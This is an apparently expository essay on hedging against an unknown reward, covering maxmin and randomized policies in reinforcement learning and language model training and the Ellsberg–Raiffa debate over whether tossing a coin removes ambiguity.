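An agent can also learn about an unknown reward by watching an expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its avoidance of collisions. The agent knows that more of each feature is better, but it doesn't know the weights $w_i$, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each feature is in effect a candidate reward, and the reward set contains all their weighted averages. The agent solves

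$$\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\big[\mu_i(\psi)-\mu_i(E)\big],$$

where $\mu_i(\psi)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $i$ under the agent's policy $\psi$, and $\mu_i(E)$ is the same total for the expert.

This is a game against an opponent who picks the weights, and Syed and Schapire solve it by simulating repeated play. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight according to how well that policy did on it compared with the expert, so features on which the agent does badly gain influence in the next round. After the last round, the agent picks one of the computed policies uniformly at random and follows it from then on.

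We can run this algorithm on the example with A, B and C by treating $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the two features and leaving out the expert. With equal weights, A and B tie, so suppose the algorithm picks A. The weight then shifts towards $r_2$, which makes B the best choice. After it picks B, the weights are equal again. The algorithm alternates between A and B and never picks C, so its output is the fair coin flip between A and B.

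The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of features. With enough rounds and enough observations of the expert, the agent's value is at least the expert's minus a small error, whatever the true weights are. It can be higher, because the agent has information about whether more or less of each feature is better.

Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must meet this guarantee by itself, since the mixture's value is an average of its policies' values. But the agent can't discard the others, because which policy meets the guarantee depends on the unknown true weights. In the example, A meets it if $r_1$ is true and B if $r_2$ is.

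In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned from an expert who drove fast, ignored other cars, and had 1.1 collisions per second. It drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second, while an older algorithm that imitates the expert had 1.1. When the expert instead tried to crash and leave the road, the algorithm learned to drive at medium speed and did neither. It learned the same behavior with no expert.

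These gains come mainly from knowing that crashes are bad. If the designer is unsure of a feature's direction and includes both the feature and its negative, the agent goes back to imitating the expert. The result without an expert also depends on how the features are scaled. A car gets at least 1/2 for speed at every step and at most 1/2 for avoiding collisions, so its speed score is never lower than its collision score. An agent that maximizes its worst-case score therefore has no reason to prefer medium speed to low speed if it avoids crashes at both.

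### A guaranteed improvement over a baseline

A company or hospital often has a policy in use and will replace it only if the new one is sure to be at least as good. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over this baseline, comparing the two policies under the same candidate each time. The usual test is stricter because it compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In one of their examples, a new policy returns 11 when the baseline returns 10, and $-9$ when the baseline returns $-10$. The new policy gains 1 in both cases, but the usual test rejects it because $-9$ is less than 10.

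In another example, no deterministic policy guarantees any gain, but a coin does:

| Option | Return in case 1 | Return in case 2 | Guaranteed gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fair coin between the two actions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first action gains 1 and 0 over the baseline and the second gains 0 and 1, the same values as A and B. Since the best deterministic guarantee is 0, no multiple of it can equal the stochastic guarantee. The transitions are uncertain in this example, but two candidate rewards could produce the same returns. Petrik and colleagues say their method extends easily to uncertain rewards.

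The coin is best here only because the agent measures gains over the baseline. An agent that applied the maxmin rule to the returns themselves would always take the second action, which returns 2 in both cases, while the coin could return 1.5.

Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the baseline's transitions as known. They tested it on a model of customers using a website and on a battery that trades electricity. In the website model, it improved on the baseline far more than standard methods did when data were scarce, and in the battery problem it did best in most cases. But the approximation reduces the task to one in which the remaining uncertainties vary independently for each state and action, and a deterministic policy is enough for that. The tests therefore support comparing policies under the same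 candidate model, but they are not evidence that randomizing helps.

### Rewarding a policy for being random

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, often with a bonus for randomness. The bonus is proportional to the policy's *entropy*, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is 0 for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that an agent trained with this bonus also maximizes its worst-case total reward over a particular set of altered rewards.

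With a single state, the proof takes a few lines. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+\alpha H(\pi),$$

where the entropy coefficient $\alpha>0$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. Now suppose that the true reward $\tilde r$ may differ from $r$, and can be any function for which

$$\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\tilde r(a)}{\alpha}\right)\le c$$

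for some positive constant $c$. Lowering an action's reward makes its term in the sum larger, so the limit works like a budget for bad surprises.

To find the worst altered reward for a given policy, write each term of the sum as $c\,q(a)$. The numbers $q(a)$ are positive and sum to at most 1, and $\tilde r(a)=r(a)-\alpha\log q(a)-\alpha\log c$. The policy's expected reward is therefore

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)-\alpha\log c.$$

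This is lowest when $\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)$ is highest. By a standard result, Gibbs' inequality, that happens when $q=\pi$. The worst case is then

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+\alpha H(\pi)-\alpha\log c,$$

which is the entropy-regularized objective minus a constant. The same policy maximizes both, whatever the value of $c$. If $c$ equals the number of actions, $r$ itself is just inside the set.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with two actions worth 2 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. If $c=2$, its worst-case expected reward is 1.62, compared with 1.5 for choosing by a fair coin and 1.31 for always taking the better action. The least favourable reward makes both actions worth 1.62, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

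Brekelmans and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, found the same pattern for a wider family of bonuses and penalties. The worst alteration removes each action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's value in that state. Husain and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, apply a similar duality argument to state-action frequencies. One of their cases penalizes a policy for departing from uniformly random choice, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus.

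In problems with many states, the limit in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the reward set depends on the policy. The alterations can be larger in some states if they are smaller in others.

### The rewards that entropy protects against

The entropy bonus and the designer's choice of $r$ determine the shape of this reward set, which may differ greatly from the rewards the designer is worried about. Suppose a designer trains an agent on $r_1$ from the example, with $\alpha=1$, and worries that $r_2$ may be true instead. The agent takes A about 52% of the time, B 19% and C 29%. Under $r_2$ this policy is worth 0.31, which is less than the 0.4 from always taking C. A larger entropy bonus moves the agent towards choosing all three actions equally often, which is worth 0.47 under either reward, but no value of $\alpha$ achieves the 0.5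 from the fair coin.

If $c$ is large enough, the reward set includes $r_2$, but it also includes many rewards that the designer has no reason to fear, and the policy hedges against all of them.

The reward set depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the example with rewards 2 and 1, listing the second action twice under different names raises its total probability from 27% to 42%. The two names refer to the same action, but the set allows their rewards to differ.

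A designer can start from the set of rewards they fear and look for a training reward that produces a hedge against them. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) prove in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that for any reward set, there is some training reward for which training with an entropy bonus produces a maxmin policy for that set. With $\alpha=1$, one such reward is the logarithm of the maxmin policy's action probabilities. However, the designer must already have solved the maxmin problem to write this reward down, as the paper acknowledges.

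The experiments in the 2021 paper do little to settle whether entropy helps with realistic mistakes in the reward. On four simulated control tasks, agents with and without the entropy bonus both earned high ordinary reward, but only those with the bonus did well under the worst altered reward. Eysenbach and Levine used their formula, $r-\log\pi$, to calculate that altered reward. Its expected value is the entropy-regularized objective, so the test mainly shows that the training algorithm succeeded in maximizing that objective.

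Their tests with physical disturbances are more informative, although they concern changes in the environment. In one simulated task, a robot had to put a peg into a hole. When the researchers moved the hole 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the agent trained with the entropy bonus still succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard agent always took the same one. The bonus also had to be large. In another task, where the researchers pushed a puck off course, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the bigger pushes.

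### Language models and sets of reward models

A language model is a stochastic policy by default. *LamPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, writes the probability of an output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one at a time. Training raises the expected value of a single reward. Randomness helps the model try different answers during training, but it doesn't hedge against other rewards.

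Many training objectives also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often an earlier version of the model. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The one-state argument carries over, and the penalized objective equals the worst case over all rewards that satisfy

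$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\tilde r(a)}{\beta}\right)\le 1.$$

An answer that the reference policy rarely gives has a small weight in this sum, so its true reward can be far below $r(a)$. The penalty therefore protects most against rewards that are too high for unusual answers. Some recent training omits the penalty and so loses this protection. For example, *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) states the objective with the penalty but sets $\beta$ to 0.

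Other recent methods handle uncertainty about the reward by scoring each answer pessimistically. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers and a reward model, trained to predict how good people would find them, picks the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) similarly picks the answer with the highest conservative estimate. It proves that the expected loss compared with the best choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the amount of data $n$ grows. Both methods give each answer a single pessimistic score, so there is no reason to randomize among the N answers. The final answer varies only because the language model generates those answers at random.

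*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to the maxmin rule. Its method keeps a set of reward models that fit people's recorded preferences nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In each round, it trains the language model to maximize its gain over the previous round's model, under whichever reward model in the set makes that gain smallest. Petrik and colleagues use the same kind of baseline comparison, but with uncertain transitions instead of uncertain rewards.

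Mixing answers can help because the same reward model has to score all of them. If one reward model scores a short answer higher and another scores a long one higher, giving each answer half the time may guarantee a gain that neither guarantees alone. A language model already samples its outputs at random, so it can represent this mixture without any added mechanism. The objective contains no separate bonus for randomness, so mixing helps only where the reward models disagree in this way. The mixture is lost if a user sets the model to always pick the most probable token.

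## Raiffa's argument: if a coin removes ambiguity, why be averse to it?

The planning and learning methods described above all treat randomizing as real protection. In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa took the same view of coin tosses and used it to object to Ellsberg. He argued that if tossing a coin can remove ambiguity, a person with a coin has no reason to pay extra for known odds.

Raiffa's comment appeared in the same journal and year as Ellsberg's article. Ellsberg (2001) quotes it and answers it at length in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his 1962 doctoral dissertation, which went unpublished for decades. Raiffa's argument concerns the two urns described earlier. Urn I contains red and black balls in unknown proportion, and Urn II contains 50 of each.

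Suppose somebody has drawn a ball from Urn I and hidden it. The bettor tosses a fair coin and bets on red after heads and on black after tails. If the ball is red, the bettor wins on heads, and if it is black, the bettor wins on tails, so the chance of winning is even in both cases. The coin therefore gives the same odds as a bet on Urn II, whatever Urn I contains. A bettor who may choose either colour can always choose by coin, so a free choice of colour in Urn I should be worth at least as much as a bet on Urn II.

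Raiffa put the question to many classes of business and statistics students. At first, most offered far more for a bet on a colour of their choice from Urn II than from Urn I, for example 35 dollars against 5. When Raiffa pointed out that they could choose the colour by tossing a coin, they eventually offered as much for Urn I as for Urn II. The bets were hypothetical and Raiffa was arguing for one answer, so the students' responses are better evidence that they can follow the argument than that people would act on it unprompted.

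Raiffa accepts that the coin hedges, and his objection depends on it, because a coin that failed to remove the ambiguity would leave the bettor with a reason to prefer Urn II. In the example with actions A, B and C, Raiffa and the maxmin agent agree that the coin between A and B is worth 0.5 under either reward. The agent treats the coin as a remedy for ambiguity, while Raiffa concludes that because the remedy is so easy to use, aversion to ambiguity gives nobody a reason to choose differently. The later view that a coin protects against nothing contradicts both of them.

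### Forty-nine white balls

With 50 winning balls in Urn II, the known urn, choosing a colour by coin flip in the other urn gives the same chance of winning, so a bettor who still prefers the known urn gives up no chance of winning. Economists have since strengthened the example by removing one winning ball from the known urn. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) use a known urn with 49 white and 51 red balls and an unknown urn with 100 balls, each green or yellow. The bettor bets on white, green or yellow, and wins if the ball drawn from the urn for that colour matches the bet.

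Nobody who assigns a probability to green will bet on white, because either green or yellow must then have a probability of at least 0.5. Yet white is a natural choice for someone averse to ambiguity, and no other single bet is better in every case. A bet on green or yellow does worse than white if the unknown urn holds fewer than 49 balls of that color.

Betting on green or yellow according to a coin flip wins half the time whatever the urn contains, while betting on white wins 49% of the time. In decision theory, the coin flip strictly *dominates* the bet on white, meaning that it has a higher expected value in every state.

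The same is true of action C, by a wider margin, since C is worth 0.4 under both candidate rewards and the coin is worth 0.5. Choosing C made sense for a maxmin agent that had to pick a single action. If the agent can toss a coin instead, and the coin is worth what Raiffa thought, choosing C is a mistake under either reward.

### Hedges without a coin

Draws from the unknown urn can replace the coin toss. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) describes a variant of the experiment in which the bettor sees two balls drawn from that urn, with the first put back before the second is drawn. Before seeing them, the bettor has to choose a bet for each of the four possible results. If a share $g$ of the balls is green, the chance of drawing green and then yellow is $g(1-g)$, and so is the chance of drawing yellow and then green. When the two balls differ,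 the two orders are therefore equally likely, whatever the urn contains.

The unknown urn thus supplies its own fair coin. Suppose the bettor plans to bet on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green. Given that the two balls differ, this plan wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\,g+\tfrac12\,(1-g)=\tfrac12,$$

while a bet on white wins 49% of the time. The plan involves no randomizing by the bettor at all, and it still dominates betting on white after both mixed results, except in an urn with only one colour, where mixed results never occur. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that some other fixed plan dominates every plan that bets on white after two or more of the four results.

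A market price can remove ambiguity in the same way as a coin. Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people stay out of the stock market, and *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) examines that explanation. In the paper's simplest example, an asset will turn out to be worth either $-1$ or 1, and its price carries no information about which. A trader may buy or sell up to one unit. Suppose a maxmin trader thinks the chance of the higher value could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, so the expected value could be anything from $-0.5$ to 0.5. If this trader sees the price first, they buy below $-0.5$, sell above 0.5 and refuse to trade in between.

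Now suppose the trader gives instructions before the price is known, as investors do with limit orders, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-1$ and 1. Instructions that copy the cautious behaviour lead to a purchase a quarter of the time, at an average price of $-0.75$, and a sale a quarter of the time, at an average price of 0.75. The expected profit is 0.375 whatever the asset's final value, which cancels out because purchases and sales are equally likely. The bolder instruction to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above 0 always leads to a trade, at an average price of $-0.5$ for purchases and 0.5 for sales. Its expected profit is 0.5, also whatever the asset's final value. Caution therefore lowers the trader's expected profit by 0.125 without reducing any risk that matters under the maxmin rule.

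Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version in which prices may carry information and the trader may dislike risk. If traders can use limit orders, then for any order that a standard model of ambiguity aversion allows, some expected-utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk would choose it too. They conclude that ordinary beliefs can explain any such trading that ambiguity aversion can.

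### Wald's complete class theorem

These examples are cases of a theorem about statistical decisions that Wald proved in the 1940s. A set of decision rules is a *complete class* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A decision maker therefore loses nothing by considering only the rules in a complete class. Wald showed that, under technical conditions, the rules that maximize expected value under some prior form a complete class. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treat the finite case, which applies to a short list of rewards and actions.

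We can plot each option as a point, with its value under $r_1$ on the horizontal axis and its value under $r_2$ on the vertical axis. A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1), and the coins that choose between them, one for each possible bias, form the straight line between them. C, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below that line, so some coins are up and to the right of C, which means they are better under both rewards.

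An agent that assigns probability $p$ to $r_1$ picks the point $(x,y)$ with the highest $px+(1-p)y$. Because C lies below the line between A and B, some point on the line scores higher than C for every $p$. If C were at (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line. No coin between A and B would then dominate it, and it would be the best option for any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The two tests always agree. If an option is not best under any prior, some randomized choice strictly dominates it. Greinecker and Kuzmics take this result from a 1984 lemma by the game theorist David Pearce.

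The agreement depends on the agent being able to flip coins. Without the line, only the three points remain and nothing dominates C, but no agent with a prior would choose it. Most theories of ambiguity aversion make their distinctive predictions in cases like this. Under these theories, an agent never chooses an option when another available option is better in every state, but it may choose C when it can choose only single actions.

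Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who makes decisions in Wald's way may have preferences that no expected-utility maximizer has, but always chooses as if maximizing expected utility. This holds even for Wald's own minimax rule. We have already seen one case, since a maxmin policy is always a best response to the least favourable prior. Kuzmics's argument covers every rule that avoids dominated options, including the maxmin rule and most of its rivals in the economics of ambiguity.

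According to Kuzmics and his co-authors (2024), the result requires that the agent be able to randomize and commit to following the outcome of the coin toss. Saito also requires the agent to believe that randomizing removes the effects of the uncertainty. An agent that meets all these conditions behaves as some expected-utility maximizer would, however much it dislikes ambiguity.

Raiffa's argument also has a use in the theory of contracts. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies an employer who keeps a worker uncertain about which of several payment rules will apply. The employer can profit from this ambiguity if the worker is averse to it and has to choose a single action, but not if the worker can randomize between actions. The coin is valuable to the worker because of the aversion to ambiguity, which fits the maxmin agent's attitude to coins better than it fits Raiffa's conclusion that the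 aversion no longer matters.

### What "as if" leaves out

Kuzmics's result concerns the choices an agent makes from a given set of options, and two agents can make the same choice for different reasons. A Bayesian who thinks $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equally likely values A, B and a coin flip between them at 0.5 each, so it is indifferent among the three and may choose the coin flip. A maxmin agent values A and B at 0 and the coin flip at 0.5, so it strictly prefers the coin flip.

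In a passage that Ellsberg quotes, Savage writes that an ideal statistician who believes in subjective probability "would not need randomization at all" and would pick the experimental design expected to reveal the most. Savage knew that statisticians like random samples anyway, and tried to explain this by their need to convince other people and guard against their own unconscious bias. Ellsberg suspected that some statisticians also randomize because their opinions are vague, the same reason a maxmin agent does.

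The two agents differ when using a coin means giving up some reward. An agent that follows the maxmin rule and has no coin takes C and expects at least 0.4, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to use one. The Bayesian with even odds already expects 0.5 from A and would give up nothing. Kuzmics's result doesn't rule out this difference, because it applies to agents that can randomize freely. Kuzmics and colleagues (2024) likewise suggest that people who choose in line with ambiguity aversion would want randomizing devices if they cannot randomize to their own satisfaction.

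The prior in the theorem also depends on which options are available, so it is not a belief that the agent carries from one decision to the next. If only A and C are available, a maxmin agent takes C, as would a Bayesian who gave $r_1$ a probability of at most 0.4. If only B and C are available, it takes C again, as would a Bayesian who gave $r_1$ a probability of at least 0.6. No coin improves on C in either case, since mixing in some A lowers the value under $r_2$, and mixing in some B lowers the value under $r_1$. No single prior fits both choices. Ellsberg found this pattern with the urns, and Raiffa's coin does not affect it unless A and B are available at the same time.

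### Ellsberg's reply

Ellsberg pointed out in the footnote about coins that when people were asked to choose between the urns, the experimenter had already fixed the colour, so they could not choose it by tossing a coin.

The dissertation goes further and accepts the hedge. Ellsberg proposed a rule that gives some weight to a best guess at the probabilities and the rest to the worst case. Let winning have a utility of 10 and losing a utility of 0, and let the bettor guess that half the balls in Urn I are red but not rule out a share as low as a quarter. With equal weights, a bet on red is worth

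$$\tfrac12\times 5+\tfrac12\times 2.5=3.75.$$

Tossing a coin to choose between red and black is worth 5 under every probability the bettor might hold, so its value under Ellsberg's rule is also 5, the same as a bet on Urn II. On this reading, Raiffa's students were following the rule both when they made low offers for Urn I and when they raised them. Ellsberg guessed that the same students would go back to offering about 5 dollars if they could bet only on red from Urn I. Raiffa had not tested this, because every student in those classes could choose the colour.

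Saito later derived the same dependence from axioms. In Saito's model, an ambiguity-averse agent pays a smaller premium for known odds if it picks the colour itself than if the experimenter does. If the agent picks the colour and fully believes that a coin removes the ambiguity, the premium falls to zero, although the agent is just as averse to ambiguity. The value of randomizing for an agent with an unknown reward therefore depends on which actions it can choose between. A hospital planner who can offer a harsh treatment, a gentle one and a compromise may do better by flipping a coin between the harsh and gentle treatments than by choosing the compromise. If the gentle treatment is out of stock, the coin no longer helps and the compromise is again the cautious choice.

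Raiffa had a second argument that avoids this reply, because in it a coin decides which bet the person holds. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, and would rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black", because in each case the odds of the first bet are known. Raiffa then offered two packages:

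| Package | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bet on red | Bet on "yellow or black" |
| Second | Bet on yellow | Bet on "red or black" |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the first package contains the bet that most people prefer, so it seems they must prefer the first package. But whichever colour comes out of the urn, each package wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, so both give the same even chance of winning. Raiffa wrote "Something must give!" and invited people to give up their preferences between the single bets.

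Ellsberg kept those preferences but rejected the inference from preferences between bets to preferences between packages. A person who prefers red to yellow when those are the only bets on offer need not prefer a package with red in it, since the coin combines an uncertain bet with another that fails when the first succeeds. This answer requires giving up the independence axiom, which Paul Samuelson had made central to expected utility theory. Under one form of the axiom, a person who is indifferent between two bets must also be indifferent between either bet and a coin toss that decides between them. The maxmin agent violates it too, since it values A and B at 0 each but the coin toss at 0.5. Ellsberg did not find the axiom easy to abandon, and admitted that he had called it "almost impregnable" in print in 1954.

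The statistician John Pratt argued the point in a private letter. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bettor bets on red or black, and the bettor chooses which of the two urns to bet on. Someone who prefers known odds will want the known urn whichever way the coin lands. According to Pratt, such a person should therefore plan to choose the known urn in both cases, since a plan to choose the unknown urn in both cases leads to certain regret after the toss. By the same logic, a plan to choose the unknown urn in only one case leads to regret half the time. The person might even pay a dollar after the toss to get out of a bet on the unknown urn.

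Ellsberg replied that he would not pay the dollar. He imagined a statistician who buys a sealed envelope containing a bet on red or a bet on black from the unknown urn. The statistician might pay 30 dollars for an envelope picked in some unknown way, but 40 dollars, the full price of a bet on the known urn, for one picked by a fair coin. If the statistician then opens the coin-picked envelope and finds a bet on red, the statistician need not pay even ten cents to exchange it for a bet with known odds. Ellsberg supported this by considering long series of independent bets. He would wager at long odds on the share of coin-picked bets he would win, but not on the share he would win of bets on red that had reached him in some unknown way.

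This position is consistent, but it makes the value of a bet depend on its history. Two people can hold identical tickets for red from the same urn, yet only one of them has reason to pay for an exchange. Someone who judges a ticket only by its possible future payoffs will agree with Pratt.

### Timing and commitment

Kuzmics and colleagues list four reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might still bet on white in the 49-ball case. The person may not think of using a coin, may not work through the argument, or may not have a coin. These three reasons would not apply to a planner that computes its policy with a linear program and draws random numbers. The fourth is that the person may not stick to the coin's result. After heads, the person holds a bet on green with unknown odds, may want to toss again, and could keep doing so until they end up betting on white. The trader with limit orders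 has the same problem. If the price turns out to be 0.2, the order sells a unit that could have an expected value of 0.5, and a maxmin trader who reconsiders then will want to cancel.

Raiffa's argument also depends on the order of events. He asked the bettor to imagine that the ball was already out of the urn, and then worked out the odds for each colour. If the bettor instead values each side of the coin separately, as an agent may do when the coin comes first, the toss is worth no more than a single bet. Greinecker and Kuzmics exclude models such as Saito's from their result because an agent in these models may value the coin this way.

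If either assumption fails, an agent that could flip a coin can still choose C without making a mistake by its own standards. Raiffa's objection to ambiguity aversion then no longer holds, and for the same reason the agent can no longer hedge by randomizing.

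## The view that the coin protects against nothing

Several economists model ambiguity-averse agents that gain nothing by tossing a coin between A and B. The agent knows before the toss that it will end up with A or B. Each has a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers C, which is worth 0.4 under both rewards, to either of them. It should therefore choose C instead of tossing the coin.

Saito gives the example of a World Cup final. A fan can bet on either team, wins 100 dollars if that team wins, and has no idea of the odds. If the fan tosses a coin to pick the team, the bet has an even chance of paying whichever team wins. But once the coin has landed, the fan has a bet on one team and knows no more about its chances than a fan who picked the same team without a coin. Similarly, a patient in the hospital who gets the harsh treatment because of a coin toss suffers as much as one whose doctor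 chose it.

### Averaging worst cases

To state this view exactly, suppose that the agent has preferences over lotteries on acts. A lottery $P$ gives the agent act $f$ with probability $P(f)$, and $f(r)$ is what the act is worth if $r$ is the true reward. The agent can find the worst case of each act and then average over the coin:

$$V_{\text{act}}(P)=\sum_f P(f)\,\min_{r} f(r).$$

Or it can average over the coin under each reward and then find the worst case:

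$$V_{\text{state}}(P)=\min_{r}\,\sum_f P(f)\,f(r).$$

As calculated earlier, the fair coin between A and B is worth 0 act by act and 0.5 state by state. Action C is worth 0.4 on either method, so it is better than the coin on the first and worse on the second.

Lu (2021), in *Random ambiguity*, values a lottery over acts by valuing each act separately. Lu argues that a coin tossed before the state is realized does not help, because the ambiguity is about the state, and that this answers Raiffa's objection to ambiguity aversion. Akita and Nakamura treat this act-by-act value as a natural extension of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to lotteries over acts.

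The act-by-act value is never higher than the state-by-state value, because it is calculated using each act's own worst reward, while the state-by-state value uses the same reward for all the acts. The two are equal if a single reward is worst for every act in the lottery. For example, a coin between A and C is worth 0.2 on both methods, since A does worst under $r_2$ and C does equally badly under either reward. The values differ only when the coin combines acts that do worst under different rewards, and only those coins could work as hedges.

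An agent that values a lottery as the average of the values of its possible acts never gains by randomizing, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. This matters for learning methods such as Syed and Schapire's apprentice, described earlier, which follows one policy picked at random (A or B in the example). Its guarantee of 0.5 is an average over the draw, and whichever policy it draws has a worst case of 0.

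If agents see no value in flipping a coin, irregular behaviour is not a sign that they are hedging. Lu describes a manager who interviews job applicants and hires some of them, while an outside analyst sees only the hiring rate. In Lu's model, the manager's set of plausible beliefs varies from one interview to the next, and the decisions vary with it. Assuming that the manager does not hedge is convenient because it lets the analyst attribute all the variation to beliefs, but this is not evidence that the assumption is true.

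Game theorists have used both methods, since a player with a mixed strategy in effect tosses a coin to choose an action. According to Saito, each method leads to implausible predictions in some games. This is one reason Saito proposes a model that takes a weighted average of the two.

### Giving up reversal of order

The two methods differ on an axiom called *reversal of order*. An agent that satisfies it doesn't care whether a coin is tossed before or after the state is resolved. For this agent, the coin between A and B is as good as a single act that yields an even lottery under each reward, and that act is worth 0.5 under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. An agent that violates the axiom can value the act at 0.5 and the coin at 0.

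Anscombe and Aumann stated reversal of order explicitly in 1963, because their agents had preferences over lotteries on acts. Many later theories start from preferences over acts alone, so they cannot represent an earlier coin toss separately. *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* traces this version of the framework to Peter Fishburn and David Schmeidler. If a theorist uses it to describe an agent that tosses a coin first, the notation builds in reversal of order without requiring the theorist to defend it.

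Giving up this axiom also answers Raiffa's argument about the two packages of bets on an urn in which only the share of red balls, one third, is known. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for yellow, 2/3 for "yellow or black" and 1/3 for "red or black". The package of red and "yellow or black" therefore has an act-by-act value of

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12.$$

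The package of yellow and "red or black" is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16.$$

The bettor prefers the first package, as Raiffa said they must. Raiffa also argued that the packages are equally good, but that step assumes reversal of order, which this bettor rejects. A bettor who averages worst cases can keep the independence axiom for coins tossed before the draw, whereas Ellsberg gave the axiom up.

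Seo (2009), in *Ambiguity and Second-Order Belief*, gave up reversal of order without using the maxmin rule. Seo's agent assigns probabilities to the different probability distributions that might be correct. It values an act by

$$\sum_{\mu} m(\mu)\;v\!\left(\sum_s \mu(s)\,u(f(s))\right),$$

where $m(\mu)$ is its confidence in distribution $\mu$. If the function $v$ flattens out as its argument rises, the agent dislikes ambiguity. For a coin tossed before the state, it averages the values of the acts.

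Suppose the agent is half confident that $r_1$ is certain and half confident that $r_2$ is, and let $v$ be the square root. A and B then score 0.5 each, so the earlier coin between them also scores 0.5. C scores $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.63$, and the later coin, which gives an even lottery under each reward, would score $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$. Like the agent that averages worst cases, this agent prefers C to the earlier coin and would prefer the later coin to C.

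Oddly, though, Seo's agent cares whether the coin comes before or after the state even when nothing is ambiguous. It values a coin that decides between a certain 1 and a certain 0 at 0.5 if the coin comes before the state and at 0.71 if it comes after. The agent that averages worst cases values this coin at 0.5 either way. Lu, like Akita and Nakamura, keeps the axiom that order is irrelevant for mixtures with acts that yield the same result in every state. The maxmin version of the view therefore gives up reversal of order only where a coin might serve as a hedge.

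### Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion

Economists often equate ambiguity aversion with a liking for randomization, which can make this view look like a contradiction. The idea of equating them comes from Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). Schmeidler's agent gives events weights that need not add up to 1. For example, it might give red and black a weight of 0.3 each, and value a bet of 1 on either colour at 0.3.

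Schmeidler defines uncertainty aversion by the same axiom about mixtures that Gilboa and Schmeidler use. The axiom concerns mixtures made state by state, where the coin is tossed after the state is determined. Epstein (1999) points out that Schmeidler's definition is specific to the setting of horse races and roulette wheels, although other economists have applied it in others. In the original setting an agent cannot choose a lottery over acts, so the definition does not restrict how the agent values one. An agent that averages worst cases is uncertainty averse by this definition. It is indifferent between A and B and prefers a coin toss between them after the state is determined, but it values a coin toss before the state the same as A or B alone.

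Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, tested whether uncertainty aversion amounts to a preference for randomizing. They modelled the coin in Savage's way, so that a state of the world includes both the colour of the ball and the side of the coin. Agents who weight events as in Schmeidler's model may strictly prefer to randomize in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, but in Savage's they are indifferent to randomizing unless they prefer one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities.

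This result gives the view less support than it seems to. Klibanoff (2001), in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, added the requirement that the coin be independent of the ambiguous state, as a real coin would be. In Savage's framework, this requirement turns uncertainty-averse agents with Schmeidler's weights into ordinary expected-utility maximizers, who have no aversion to ambiguity. Maxmin agents with sets of probabilities can meet the requirement and still be averse to ambiguity. The indifference that Eichberger and Kelsey found may therefore come from a poor fit between Schmeidler's weights and independent coins.

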